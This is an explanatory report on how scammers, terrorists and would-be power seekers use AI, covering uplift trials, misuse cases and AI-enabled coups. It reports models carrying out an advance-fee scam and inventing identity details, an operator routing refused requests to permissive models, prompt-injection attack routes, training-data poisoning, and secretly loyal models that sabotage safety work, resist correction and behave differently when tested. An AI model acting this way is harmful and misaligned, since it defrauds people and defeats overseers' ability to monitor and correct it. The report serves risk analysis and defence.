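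The main evidence on longer deceptions is still the week-long trial by Gressel and colleagues, in which volunteers installed an app more often for an AI partner than for a human one. They also gave the AI higher trust scores, and most sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages. Several described it as a good listener, and one called it "almost addictive". However, the human partners recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, under different pretexts, so some of the gap in installation rates may reflect which app people wanted. Ten of the 32 people who started the study also dropped out. The higher trust scores don't depend on the app, and they fit the complaint that tired human operators managing dozens of chats are poor listeners.

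For ethical reasons, none of these studies measured financial losses, so it is largely a guess how much more money scammers could take from real victims by using AI.

### Whether the models go along with it

Companies that provide AI models can refuse to let them run scams, and Squire, of the security company F-Secure, tested how well this works. Ten models, most of them current in the autumn of 2026, played a seller who offers free patio furniture online and asks for a delivery fee in advance. In the real scam, the furniture never arrives. The instructions used no tricks to get around safeguards, but they also never used the word "scam". The same model played the buyer, as one of four characters ranging from gullible to guarded.

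Of the 1,200 conversations, 737 (61%) ended with the buyer paying in advance, usually by the third exchange. Running both sides of every conversation cost at most $18, or about 2.5 cents per payment. Insiders had told Gressel and colleagues that AI cost more than trafficked labour. That may still be true for romance scams that last weeks, but it seems unlikely for a scam this short.

The simulated buyers' instructions spelled out what would make them pay, so the payment rates were partly predetermined and are little guide to how real people would behave. The experiment does measure the sellers' behavior, which varied widely. Grok 4.7 refused in all 120 of its conversations. Meta's Muse Spark often stopped to warn the buyer. Claude Opus 5.5 seldom refused but usually rewrote the deal so that the buyer paid only on delivery, which removes the fraud. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot,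 got paid in 93% of the conversations it didn't refuse or abandon. When guarded buyers asked for proof of identity, it gave 16 of them an invented phone number, and all 16 paid.

Among the conversations where the model's reasoning was readable, Squire counted 133 in which the model noticed the problem and took the money anyway. Claude Sonnet 5.5 justified taking the money with the thought "I do intend to deliver", although it had no furniture to deliver. It judged its own honesty as a character in a story, when it should have considered the risk to the buyer.

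A scammer needs only one willing model, so when the strictest models refuse, they protect people mainly by pushing scammers towards weaker or less convenient ones. A scammer can also hide more than Squire did. The instructions for the dating-app personas looked like those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single conversation revealed how the studio made its money. Claude stayed in character in almost every exchange that Anthropic sampled. Training a model to refuse wouldn't have helped much there, so Anthropic had to look at the accounts and how they were connected.

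### Reported losses

Americans reported losing $20.877 billion to internet crime in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to Help Net Security's summary of the FBI's annual figures, *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Fraud accounted for $17.7 billion of this. AARP reported that people aged 60 and over lost $7.7 billion, up about 60%. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, keeps a separate count. Its latest total was $15.9 billion, from 3 million reports, according to Orrick's *FTC testifies before Congress on fraud prevention and consumer protection* (2026). Victims can report to both agencies, so the two totals can't be added together.

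For the first time, the FBI also counted complaints that mentioned AI. PPC Land reported 22,364 of them, with losses of more than $893 million. The losses were about 4% of the total reported and came to roughly $40,000 per complaint, nearly twice the average for all internet crime.

The 4% figure is hard to interpret. Victims can mention AI only if they noticed it, and few would notice that a chatbot had polished a scammer's grammar. If most syndicates now use AI the way Gressel's interviewees do, the true share of fraud that involves AI must be much higher. But a victim might also mention AI only because the fake investment was supposedly in an AI company. And even when scammers did use AI, it didn't necessarily cause the loss, since many of these scams would have gone ahead without it. The FTC found that losses to impostors nearly tripled between 2020 and 2025, to $3.5 billion, a period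 that began well before ChatGPT existed.

Many victims never report the crime. Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) tries to correct for this and estimates losses of $148.2 billion for 2025, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud. Both numbers are about seven times the FBI's, so the AI estimate seems to have all the problems of the FBI's count, plus a large and uncertain multiplier.

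In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it to run them. This is good news, because a free second opinion can protect someone's savings, but the estimate compares numbers of uses, not amounts of harm. Suppose a scammer asks ChatGPT to translate one text message and sends it to 10,000 people, three of whom ask ChatGPT whether it's genuine. The ratio is three to one in favour of the defenders, but the other 9,997 people got no help. People who ask are also already suspicious, unlike the most likely victims. OpenAI can count only the scams it recognises, and a request to translate a friendly message looks innocent. The figure also leaves out scammers who use other companies' models.

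### Extortion

Extortionists break into an organisation, copy its data and threaten to publish it unless the organisation pays. They make large demands of a few targets, so the expensive part is skilled technical labour rather than conversation. They want an AI system that can find its way around an unfamiliar network, write the software each job needs and pick out what is valuable in a mass of stolen files.

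In August 2025 Anthropic described a campaign of this kind against at least 17 organisations, in which AI did a strikingly large share of the work for the time. The company's September 2026 report suggests that relying on AI this heavily has since become fairly common. The report covers several criminals whom Anthropic suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. One of them broke into a software provider and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours this person collected login credentials for more than 40 organisations, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, the attackers took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to increase the pressure on the company.

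AI probably helps hackers more than it helps scammers. A syndicate with a hundred coerced workers can already hold many conversations, but it can't easily hire a hundred skilled hackers. Anthropic judged that AI had closed much of the gap between well-funded state teams and individuals, but it based this on its own investigations, and companies choose which cases to publish. ShinyHunters was also stealing data on a large scale before it had this kind of help, so it isn't clear how many of these victims would have escaped without AI.

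### Whether criminals would tamper with AI

Banerjee and Aarne think criminals have better ways to make money than corrupting AI models, but they consider one way it might be profitable. If investment funds came to rely on AI for trading advice, someone could poison a model's training data so that it favoured certain shares, buy those shares first, and sell once the advice had pushed up the price. They think this scheme has too many ways to fail. The attacker couldn't predict how much the model would influence real trades, would have to time the purchases around somebody else's training schedule, and might attract regulators' attention.

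This argument is convincing for attacks on training. A dishonest shopkeeper could spend the money better elsewhere, because poisoning the data is slow and uncertain, and post-training may undo much of the effect, as it did with the product bias that Graf and colleagues planted.

But criminals can change an assistant's answers without tampering with the model, because many assistants read webpages, emails and reviews before they reply, and anyone can write those. Criminals can use prompt injection, or an ordinary lie on a convincing page may sometimes be enough. Both are far cheaper than corrupting the model's training, can work the same day, and need no access to the AI company.

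A fake customer-support number shows why this might appeal to a scammer. Someone asks an assistant how to reach their bank, and the assistant finds a page the scammer planted and gives them the scammer's number. The victim makes the call, so the scammer doesn't have to cold-call anyone. The scammer also doesn't have to spend long building trust, because the number came from an assistant the victim already relies on. Suppose, again with invented figures, that planting the pages costs $500 and 100 people call. If 5% of them lose $1,000 each, the scammer makes $4,500. Two more victims would bring in another $2,000 at almost no extra cost.

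The technique has worked in at least one demonstration. Heiding and Lermen cite a 2025 report by the security researcher Figueroa, who described how hidden text in an email could trigger false security warnings in Gmail. According to the FTC, some of the costliest impersonation scams begin with a false security alert, often one that appears to come from a bank, and people then move their money to "protect" it. An alert inside the victim's own email program would presumably be more believable than one from a stranger.

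People are also already planting text to influence what AI systems recommend. Some of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were meant to manipulate somebody's reputation. Much of this may be closer to aggressive marketing than to crime, and injections seldom worked in their trials. Still, a business that hides text to get its product recommended uses the same method a scammer would use to promote a fake shop. Anthropic also lists prompt injection of AI software among the methods of opportunistic hackers, and the ShinyHunters affiliates stole companies' access keys for AI services. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations at the owner's expense.

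Shopping agents could make such attacks more profitable, because if an agent can pay, a person loses the last chance to reconsider. Squire's experiment offers some evidence, since its buyers were also AI models. Three of the four buyer characters paid a stranger in advance in 87–92% of the conversations where the seller played along. Their instructions made them fairly trusting, so a real shopping agent might do much better. But one buyer dismissed a genuine warning that it was being scammed as a prompt injection. An agent trained to distrust text from strangers may also reject warnings that would protect it.

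So Banerjee and Aarne are probably right that criminals won't spend much on corrupting models. But their argument doesn't apply to attacks through the pages and messages that a model reads, because these attacks cost little and can lead directly to a payment. It is much less clear how much money criminals are making this way. A victim who calls a false number may never learn where the assistant found it, and would probably report the call as an ordinary impersonation scam.

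## Terrorists and others who want mass harm

Very few people want to kill strangers in large numbers, so these actors are far rarer than scammers, but each could do much more harm.

### Groups, lone attackers and cults

Most terrorist organisations have political goals, such as overthrowing a government or founding a religious state. They need recruits, money and some public sympathy, and indiscriminate killing can drive supporters away. They usually already have ordinary weapons and people who know how to use them. A group like Boko Haram, a jihadist movement that has fought the Nigerian state since 2009, mainly wants AI to make it better at what it already does.

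Lone attackers have little money and no colleagues, and they tend to use whatever weapons they can get, such as a knife, a car, a gun or a home-made bomb. A chatbot can give them the answers or encouragement that an accomplice would have provided. Before Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, he told a companion chatbot about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and the chatbot responded with approval.

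A few groups have wanted mass death for its own sake, usually because they believed the world had to end before it could be saved. The best-documented is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that an apocalyptic war was coming. By the early 1990s it had thousands of members, assets probably worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and recruits with degrees in chemistry, biology and medicine.

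Aum spent years trying to make biological weapons. It released what it had made in and around Tokyo, with no known casualties, and its anthrax was a harmless strain. It killed eight people with the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Thousands more needed treatment. Aum had planned to do far more harm, and had built a factory meant to produce sarin by the tonne. It had practical as well as religious motives, and the subway attack was partly an attempt to disrupt a police raid that its leaders expected.

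### What they want from AI

Propaganda is the most common use. It is also the closest to fraud, because an extremist network can post thousands of messages that almost everyone ignores and still gain from the few that work. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague, cites research that found both jihadist and far-right networks using AI to make and spread propaganda. A recruiter could also leave the long conversations with prospects to a chatbot, as the dating-app studio did with its customers. It's much easier to count AI-made posts than to find out whether they recruit anyone.

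Organised groups also want help with planning. Antonia Juelich, a researcher with the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, both of the movement's main factions used AI for weapons support, tactical planning, operational security and reviews of past missions. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that both factions had set up dedicated AI units and that ISIS had trained Boko Haram commanders to get around chatbots' safeguards. Former members cannot say how many attacks would have failed without chatbots. They described conventional uses, such as making more powerful explosives and maintaining weapons better.

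The most worrying request is for technical help, where the AI explains a difficult procedure or works out why an attempt failed. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports findings by the monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism that an Al Qaeda-aligned cell used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before a deadly explosion near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025.

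Lone attackers have made similar requests. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) describes three cases from early 2025. A man who had consulted ChatGPT activated a bomb in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump Hotel in Las Vegas, then shot himself dead before it went off. A teenager in Israel consulted ChatGPT before trying to stab a policeman. The attacker who killed 14 people in New Orleans prepared with Meta's AI-enabled smart glasses, though he may have used only their built-in camera and not the AI. ICCT has identified at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025.

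These cases show that attackers, like many other people, now use chatbots, but they are weak evidence that chatbots made the attackers more capable. The Las Vegas attacker was a serving special forces soldier who presumably already knew something about explosives, and a knife attack requires no help from a chatbot. Chat records can also expose a plotter, as search histories do.

### Why a single failure matters more here

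Chatbots often fail to refuse requests that could help terrorists and other attackers. Tech Against Terrorism sent more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases to 27 models, and 32% of the requests produced "genuinely usable" information, the German broadcaster DW reported. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as would-be attackers to ten leading chatbots. Eight helped in more than half of their responses, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Perplexity helped every time, and Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its responses.

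Claude still failed in a later test. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that US government investigators posing as ordinary customers got Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to help plan a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the power grid. Failures like these show that a persistent person can often get an answer, but not how much the answer would add to what a plotter could find with a search engine.

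Persistence matters more for a terrorist than for a scammer. Suppose, with an invented figure, that a safeguard blocks 99% of harmful requests. A syndicate that needs 100,000 messages gets only about 1,000, so it loses nearly all its business. A terrorist who needs just one answer can keep asking. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

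1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

A safeguard that defeats the scammer therefore fails against the terrorist more often than not. If the provider closes the account after five attempts, the terrorist's chance of success falls to about 5%, but they can open another account. With an open-weight model, there is no account to close, and the terrorist can ask in private as often as they like.

A real attack usually requires more than one answer from a chatbot, and a novice may not recognise the right one. The would-be attacker also has to obtain materials, do the work and stay hidden. Although an attacker can keep questioning a chatbot until one attempt works, defenders can have the advantage over the whole plot because the police or a suspicious supplier need to stop it only once.

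### What the uplift trials found

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether AI gives novices expert knowledge. Researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and UC Berkeley tested 57 people with little or no biology experience across eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks, all done on a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy did the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and most of them did a single coding task, either with or without AI. Participants working with AI could use several leading models from mid-2025, and those working without it could use the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

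People with AI were "4.16 times more accurate", with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of right to wrong answers in the two conditions. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The odds ratio calculated from those rounded percentages is

(0.17 ÷ 0.83) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 3.9,

which is close to the published figure. It's a large improvement, though novices with AI still got more than four-fifths of the answers wrong.

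On a test of troubleshooting in virology, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI, who had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often scored higher still on their own, which suggests that the novices didn't make full use of them.

AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where novices scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without. Both groups had received the main scientific paper on the subject. Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed the need to search for the right information, which may be where AI helps most. An error in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected this task.

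Of the participants with AI, 89.6% gave no sign that safeguards had caused them difficulty. The researchers suggest that plausible but wrong answers might deter misuse better than refusals, because a determined person who is refused knows to try something else. Wrong answers would also mislead honest biologists, who far outnumber terrorists.

People who know what to do in a laboratory may still be unable to do it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices with the practical work. They randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with minimal laboratory experience, to use either AI and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked on five tasks modelled on the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They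 had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols or teachers, and they worked with a virus that doesn't cause disease. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology requests.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it. AI made no detectable difference to the main outcome, but with only nine successes in total, a real difference could easily have gone undetected. The 95% confidence interval for AI's effect runs from a 76% reduction in the success rate to a rate more than two and a half times as high.

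The AI group did somewhat better on other measures. For example, 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A later analysis combining the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range, from 0.74 to 2.62, included no benefit.

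Participants' own judgements of the AI models were less favourable. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and people in the AI group found the models less helpful as the weeks went on. The models often gave them wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

### What the developers conclude

Both trials used models that are now more than a year old. Evidence on newer models comes mostly from their developers, which increasingly assume a model is dangerous if they can't show otherwise. In July 2025 OpenAI gave its ChatGPT agent a "High" rating for biological and chemical risk, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and chose the rating as a precaution, according to the *ChatGPT agent* system card, the safety document published with the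 model. GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, but its biological and chemical rating remained High, Notebookcheck reported.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. In its September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic was not certain that the model had crossed CB-1 but treated it as if it had, and concluded that it had not crossed CB-2.

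That conclusion relies heavily on the judgement of experts who tried to plan attacks with the model's safeguards removed. On a scale from 0 (no more useful than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert), the biologists gave the model a median of 2. Two of the three chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while the third gave it 0. Reviewers said its answers contained few new ideas, included large errors of scale, and dismissed practical obstacles until someone challenged them. People who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, so it is less reliable for novices.

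In a less reassuring exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams had a specialist in plant disease, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. This was defensive work on paper, but it suggests that AI can largely make up for a missing specialist, which is the kind of help a team of attackers would want.

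MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique, objected that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human tests. There were only three chemists, and their scores covered nearly the whole scale, so a different panel might easily have reached a different conclusion.

A model that falls short of CB-2 can still be harmful. Anthropic said that the earlier Mythos 5, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This suggests that safeguards now prevent much of the harm that models' lack of knowledge used to prevent.

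### Whether knowledge is the real obstacle

Sceptics argue that attackers have always had enough information but lack hands-on skill, suitable materials, and an organisation that can keep a difficult project going in secret. On this view, a chatbot that passes virology exams would help them little.

Aum Shinrikyo is good evidence for the sceptics. It had money, privacy, equipment and trained scientists, and its biological weapons still failed. A lone attacker has almost none of these advantages. The trial by Hong and colleagues also supports the sceptics, since it tested hands-on work and found no clear benefit from AI. The trial by Zhang and colleagues isn't evidence against their objection, because its participants did no laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, compares the two trials and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than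 for laboratory work.

However, Aum failed partly for lack of knowledge. A specialist might have noticed that its anthrax was harmless. Its scientists lacked experience with the weapons they were trying to make, and an AI system that could diagnose a failed experiment might have helped them more than it would help a complete novice. The review makes a similar point about people with some university training in biology, who can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. Other failures came from haste and from Asahara's hold over his followers. AI would not have solved these problems, and an assistant that plays down practical obstacles might have made them worse.

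In the laboratory trial, hands-on skill was a high barrier but not an absolute one. Nine people with little experience completed the core tasks in eight weeks without a teacher, five of them without AI. A patient attacker could practise for longer, and newer models may make fewer of the mistakes that frustrated the participants.

Neither trial tested the other obstacles. Hong and colleagues' participants had a stocked laboratory and no need to hide their work. Nobody has run a trial of whether AI helps people obtain restricted materials or keep a group together in secret, and an ethical one would be hard to design. The objection is strongest for lone novices, who face all these obstacles at once, and weaker for organisations that already have skilled people and equipment and lack only some expertise.

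### Weapons work on Claude

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse includes several such organisations. It describes six conventional weapons cases, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four cases, the actors used Claude to develop weapons software or specifications. In the other two, they gathered intelligence on foreign weapons or bought goods for Russian customers while hiding the destination.

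The Yemeni case comes closest to involving an armed group with political goals. A cell in the north of the country was working on a guided rocket and two longer-range missile programmes. Anthropic doesn't name an organisation behind it, but the Houthi movement, which the United States lists as a terrorist organisation, controls most of northern Yemen. The cell used Claude in place of human software engineers, running several copies at once to write code, do research and check the results. Safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but some got through, partly because it spread the work over many sessions and hid what the software was for.

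The cell test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why. It already had the hardware and some people who could use it, so the obstacles the sceptics raised did not apply. It was short of programmers, whom AI can replace unusually well. Anthropic found no evidence that the cell had fielded a working weapon, but the cell had already built an offline simulation toolkit, which banning its accounts could not take away.

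The five biological cases involve working scientists, most with links to state-supported research, and Anthropic does not accuse them of intending harm. In one, its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work at a military research institute to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The request led investigators to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator was back within days and built a feature that redirected requests to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. Claude wrote much of the code because the operator had described the feature as a fix for excessive refusals.

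Safeguards worked better in the second case, where a researcher was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers confined this person to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. In the third case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers let it through because the project aimed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The last two cases concerned toxins that might become medicines or weapons, and the classifiers barely interfered.

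None of this is evidence that terrorists are close to a biological weapon. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. But the cases do expose a weakness in judging requests one at a time. A classifier can recognise a famous pathogen, but it can't detect a competent biologist's intent behind a reasonable-looking experiment. Anthropic has concluded that it can safely offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only to vetted users. Vetting would keep out an unknown terrorist more reliably than it would a state scientist with respectable credentials.

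### Terrorists who tamper with AI

Terrorists could also attack AI systems that other people trust. Banerjee and Aarne expect terrorists who attempt this to have limited means and to rely on crudely poisoning public data. 250 poisoned documents made experimental models produce gibberish. Even a small group could write that many, though getting them past a company's filters would be harder.

It is less clear what a terrorist would gain from poisoning training data. Terrorists usually want to choose when an attack happens and make sure people notice it. Someone who poisons the data may wait months to learn whether it worked, and the developer could blame any odd behaviour on an ordinary fault. A group might hope to make a popular chatbot give dangerous advice, but post-training would probably weaken such a broad change. Poisoning could also remove a model's safeguards, as the text planted in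 DeepSeek's training data did, but a group that wants an unrestricted model can more easily download one and alter it.

Prompt injection would suit terrorists better, since it lets them choose the target and the timing. A hijacked agent that only answers email could leak secrets or spread a false alarm, but one that controls industrial equipment could injure people.

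## Actors who want power

A head of state, a general or the chief executive of an AI company may control the safeguards that scammers and terrorists have to get past. They can also have lawful access to the most capable systems and respectable reasons for wanting fewer restrictions. An executive can say that monitoring slows down research, and a president can cite national security. A foreign intelligence service has no authority over the safeguards, but it can recruit someone who does.

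Their requests are also harder to recognise as harmful. A request for help with a bomb arouses suspicion, but a president who wants military software to obey the commander-in-chief is asking for something many constitutions already provide. This becomes dangerous if the president later gives an illegal order and nobody is left to refuse it.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe in *AI-Enabled Coups* how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a state, even an established democracy. They make no claim about how many leaders would want to do this, and they expect the most likely plotter to start with a more modest goal. Their argument is about AI that outperforms top human experts at tasks such as strategy, hacking and weapons development, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. No system could do all this when they wrote in April 2025.

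### Why coups have needed other people

Even a dictator depends on soldiers to use force, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. In 1973 President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating him, and the Justice Department's two most senior officials left rather than carry out the order. The third in line obeyed, so refusal is not a perfect check, but the departures turned the order into a public scandal.

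A coup doesn't necessarily take many people. Davidson and colleagues cite one in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 that used 60 troops, and one in Ghana in 1981 that used ten. Such plots can work with a few active supporters if the rest of the army doesn't intervene. But the plotter has to sound out some of these people beforehand, and one of them might report the plot. In mature democracies, soldiers tend to stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same, so coup attempts are rare.

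Davidson and colleagues identify three developments that could free a plotter from this dependence: AI workforces that obey one leader, exclusive access to powerful AI, and secret loyalties.

### A workforce loyal to one leader

An AI workforce could be openly designed to obey one person. In an example from Davidson and colleagues, a country facing a military rival hurries to replace soldiers with AI-controlled robots. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which takes priority when the two conflict. The robots may then carry out some illegal orders that soldiers would have refused.

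A better rule is hard to write. A robot that obeys only lawful orders has to determine which orders are lawful, perhaps during a crisis in which a court and a president disagree, and it may have only the information its commander has given it. Military AI in 2025 followed instructions and left legality to human operators, which works only as long as there are human operators. Davidson and colleagues also worry that a leader could use an AI adviser to search for a legal loophole that the robots would accept but no officer would take seriously.

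AI could also replace civil servants, which would not require robots. Governments leave some of their legal powers unused for lack of staff, and AI officials could carry out surveillance, censorship and selective prosecutions that human officials are too few or too reluctant to attempt. After a takeover, strikes would be much less effective if AI could do the strikers' work. The new ruler could even use AI to replace the allies who had helped them take power.

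A leader would have to demand this obedience openly, which would give legislators, judges and journalists a chance to block it. Davidson and colleagues expect such scrutiny but doubt it would hold up in a war or another emergency. The military version also requires more autonomous forces than any country has fielded, so the civilian version could arrive sooner.

### Exclusive access to powerful AI

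A plotter may also need hackers, lawyers, strategists and weapons engineers, and any of them could expose the plot. Someone with sole access to AI that outperformed these experts could do without them.

Davidson and colleagues estimate how much labour one company might command by 2030. They start from a forecast that the largest AI company will then have computers capable of about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates of the human brain's equivalent range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain does, the number of human-level workers the company could run would lie between

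10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million and 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion.

This range is too wide to be very useful as a forecast, but even its lower end is far more staff than any conspirator could recruit in secret.

The number of leading developers could shrink, because costs are rising and the first company to automate AI research might pull far ahead. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that software improvements alone would deliver three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI research is fully automated. A government might also merge the leading projects for security. Executives could withhold the most dangerous abilities from the public and most employees but keep access themselves, and human researchers would lose access when they lost their jobs.

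With such an advantage, a president's inner circle could hack the army's autonomous weapons, disabling some and commandeering others. If one company's AI had designed most of these weapons, they might share the same flaws. In another of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, a company openly builds a huge industry of factories and robots, then switches it to making armed drones when the government tries to break the company up. This seems harder, since factories need land, electricity and suppliers, which a government can cut off if it acts in time. An elected leader could also take a more familiar route, using AI for campaigning, surveillance and lawsuits against opponents, and removing the limits on the office one at a time.

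AI companies have already handed over much of their own work to AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code added to the company's systems, and the share of AI research and development that Claude led rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people review about 50 of those, which is at most one in a million of all records.

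People still set the overall direction of research and decide whether to release a model. According to Pistillo and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with AI escaping human control, leading companies expect AI to develop its own successors without human involvement by 2027 or 2028. Automating this work would also remove the employees who might notice an executive misusing the company's AI.

### Secret loyalties

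A secret loyalty lets someone control an AI system without having to argue openly for that control, because the army or government using the system believes it is an ordinary one. The person it serves might be outside the chain of command. Davidson and colleagues think a company executive is the most likely candidate. The executive could tell an obedient AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors until some of them were running weapons or government offices. This conspiracy might involve only one person, whereas a human conspiracy on the same scale would have thousands of members, any of whom might talk.

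*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) sorts secret loyalties by when they become active and by how freely the model chooses its actions.

| | The attacker fixes the action in advance | The model chooses its own actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Active only in certain conditions** | A coding model adds a security flaw whenever a request mentions a particular year | A research model behaves normally until it recognises that it is working on AI safety, then sabotages the work and tries to pass its loyalty on to the next model |
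| **Always active** | A model drops its usual refusals whenever a task would benefit the principal | A model looks for ways to help the principal in everything it does, and acts whenever it expects to get away with it |

The coding example comes from Kwon's essay *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*. The others come from *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (2026), Banerjee's follow-up to the work with Aarne.

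The coding model has an ordinary backdoor, which Kwon compares to a reflex. The model that is always looking for ways to help has a goal instead. It has to work out what its principal wants, whether the current situation offers an opportunity, and how likely someone is to notice. Davidson and colleagues reserve the term "secret loyalty" for this flexible kind, while Kwon and colleagues include all four. Writers who disagree about whether secret loyalties already exist or are still some way off may therefore be thinking of different parts of the table.

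In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, nobody put the behaviour there on purpose, and it wasn't a secret loyalty in the full sense. It was also fairly easy to spot because Grok displayed its searches, whereas a model that had absorbed Musk's opinions during training would have had no need to search for them. Still, a widely used model was deferring to one powerful person, its developer hadn't announced this, and outsiders had no good way to tell whether it was an accident.

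### What a catastrophe would require

Banerjee argues that a secret loyalty could cause a catastrophe only if the model was loyal in the way its principal intended, could hide that loyalty, and was capable enough and well enough placed to act on it.

An attacker must be able to train the intended loyalty into a model. Banerjee considers this condition met or nearly met, because planted loyalties have behaved as intended in published experiments. Training could still easily produce the wrong loyalty. When researchers trained models on insecure code, the models became malicious on unrelated subjects too. Banerjee imagines the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un trying to make Claude nudge conversations about Korea in his government's favour, but getting a model that supports dictators everywhere, which users would soon notice.

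That seems right only for simple loyalties. One of those experiments, Phantom Transfer, produced a model that named the United Kingdom as its favourite country. Kwon points out that this is far from a model that plans on someone's behalf and weighs the risk of detection. A principal could also misjudge the training. Davidson and colleagues warn that a plotter might stage a successful coup with AI systems that only appeared loyal, and then lose power to them.

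A planted loyalty would also have to last, but companies keep training their models after release, which could weaken or remove it. An attacker would therefore want a model that resists correction, which is harder to produce than one that only favours somebody.

Banerjee is least sure about concealment. A human spy can think in private, but a company can read much of a model's written reasoning and control every channel through which it communicates. Banerjee compares the model to a spy permanently attached to a brain monitor while a team watches for suspicious thoughts. However, this monitoring works only if someone does it, and Pistillo and colleagues report that models are getting better at recognising tests and behaving differently in them. Standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had trained to misbehave.

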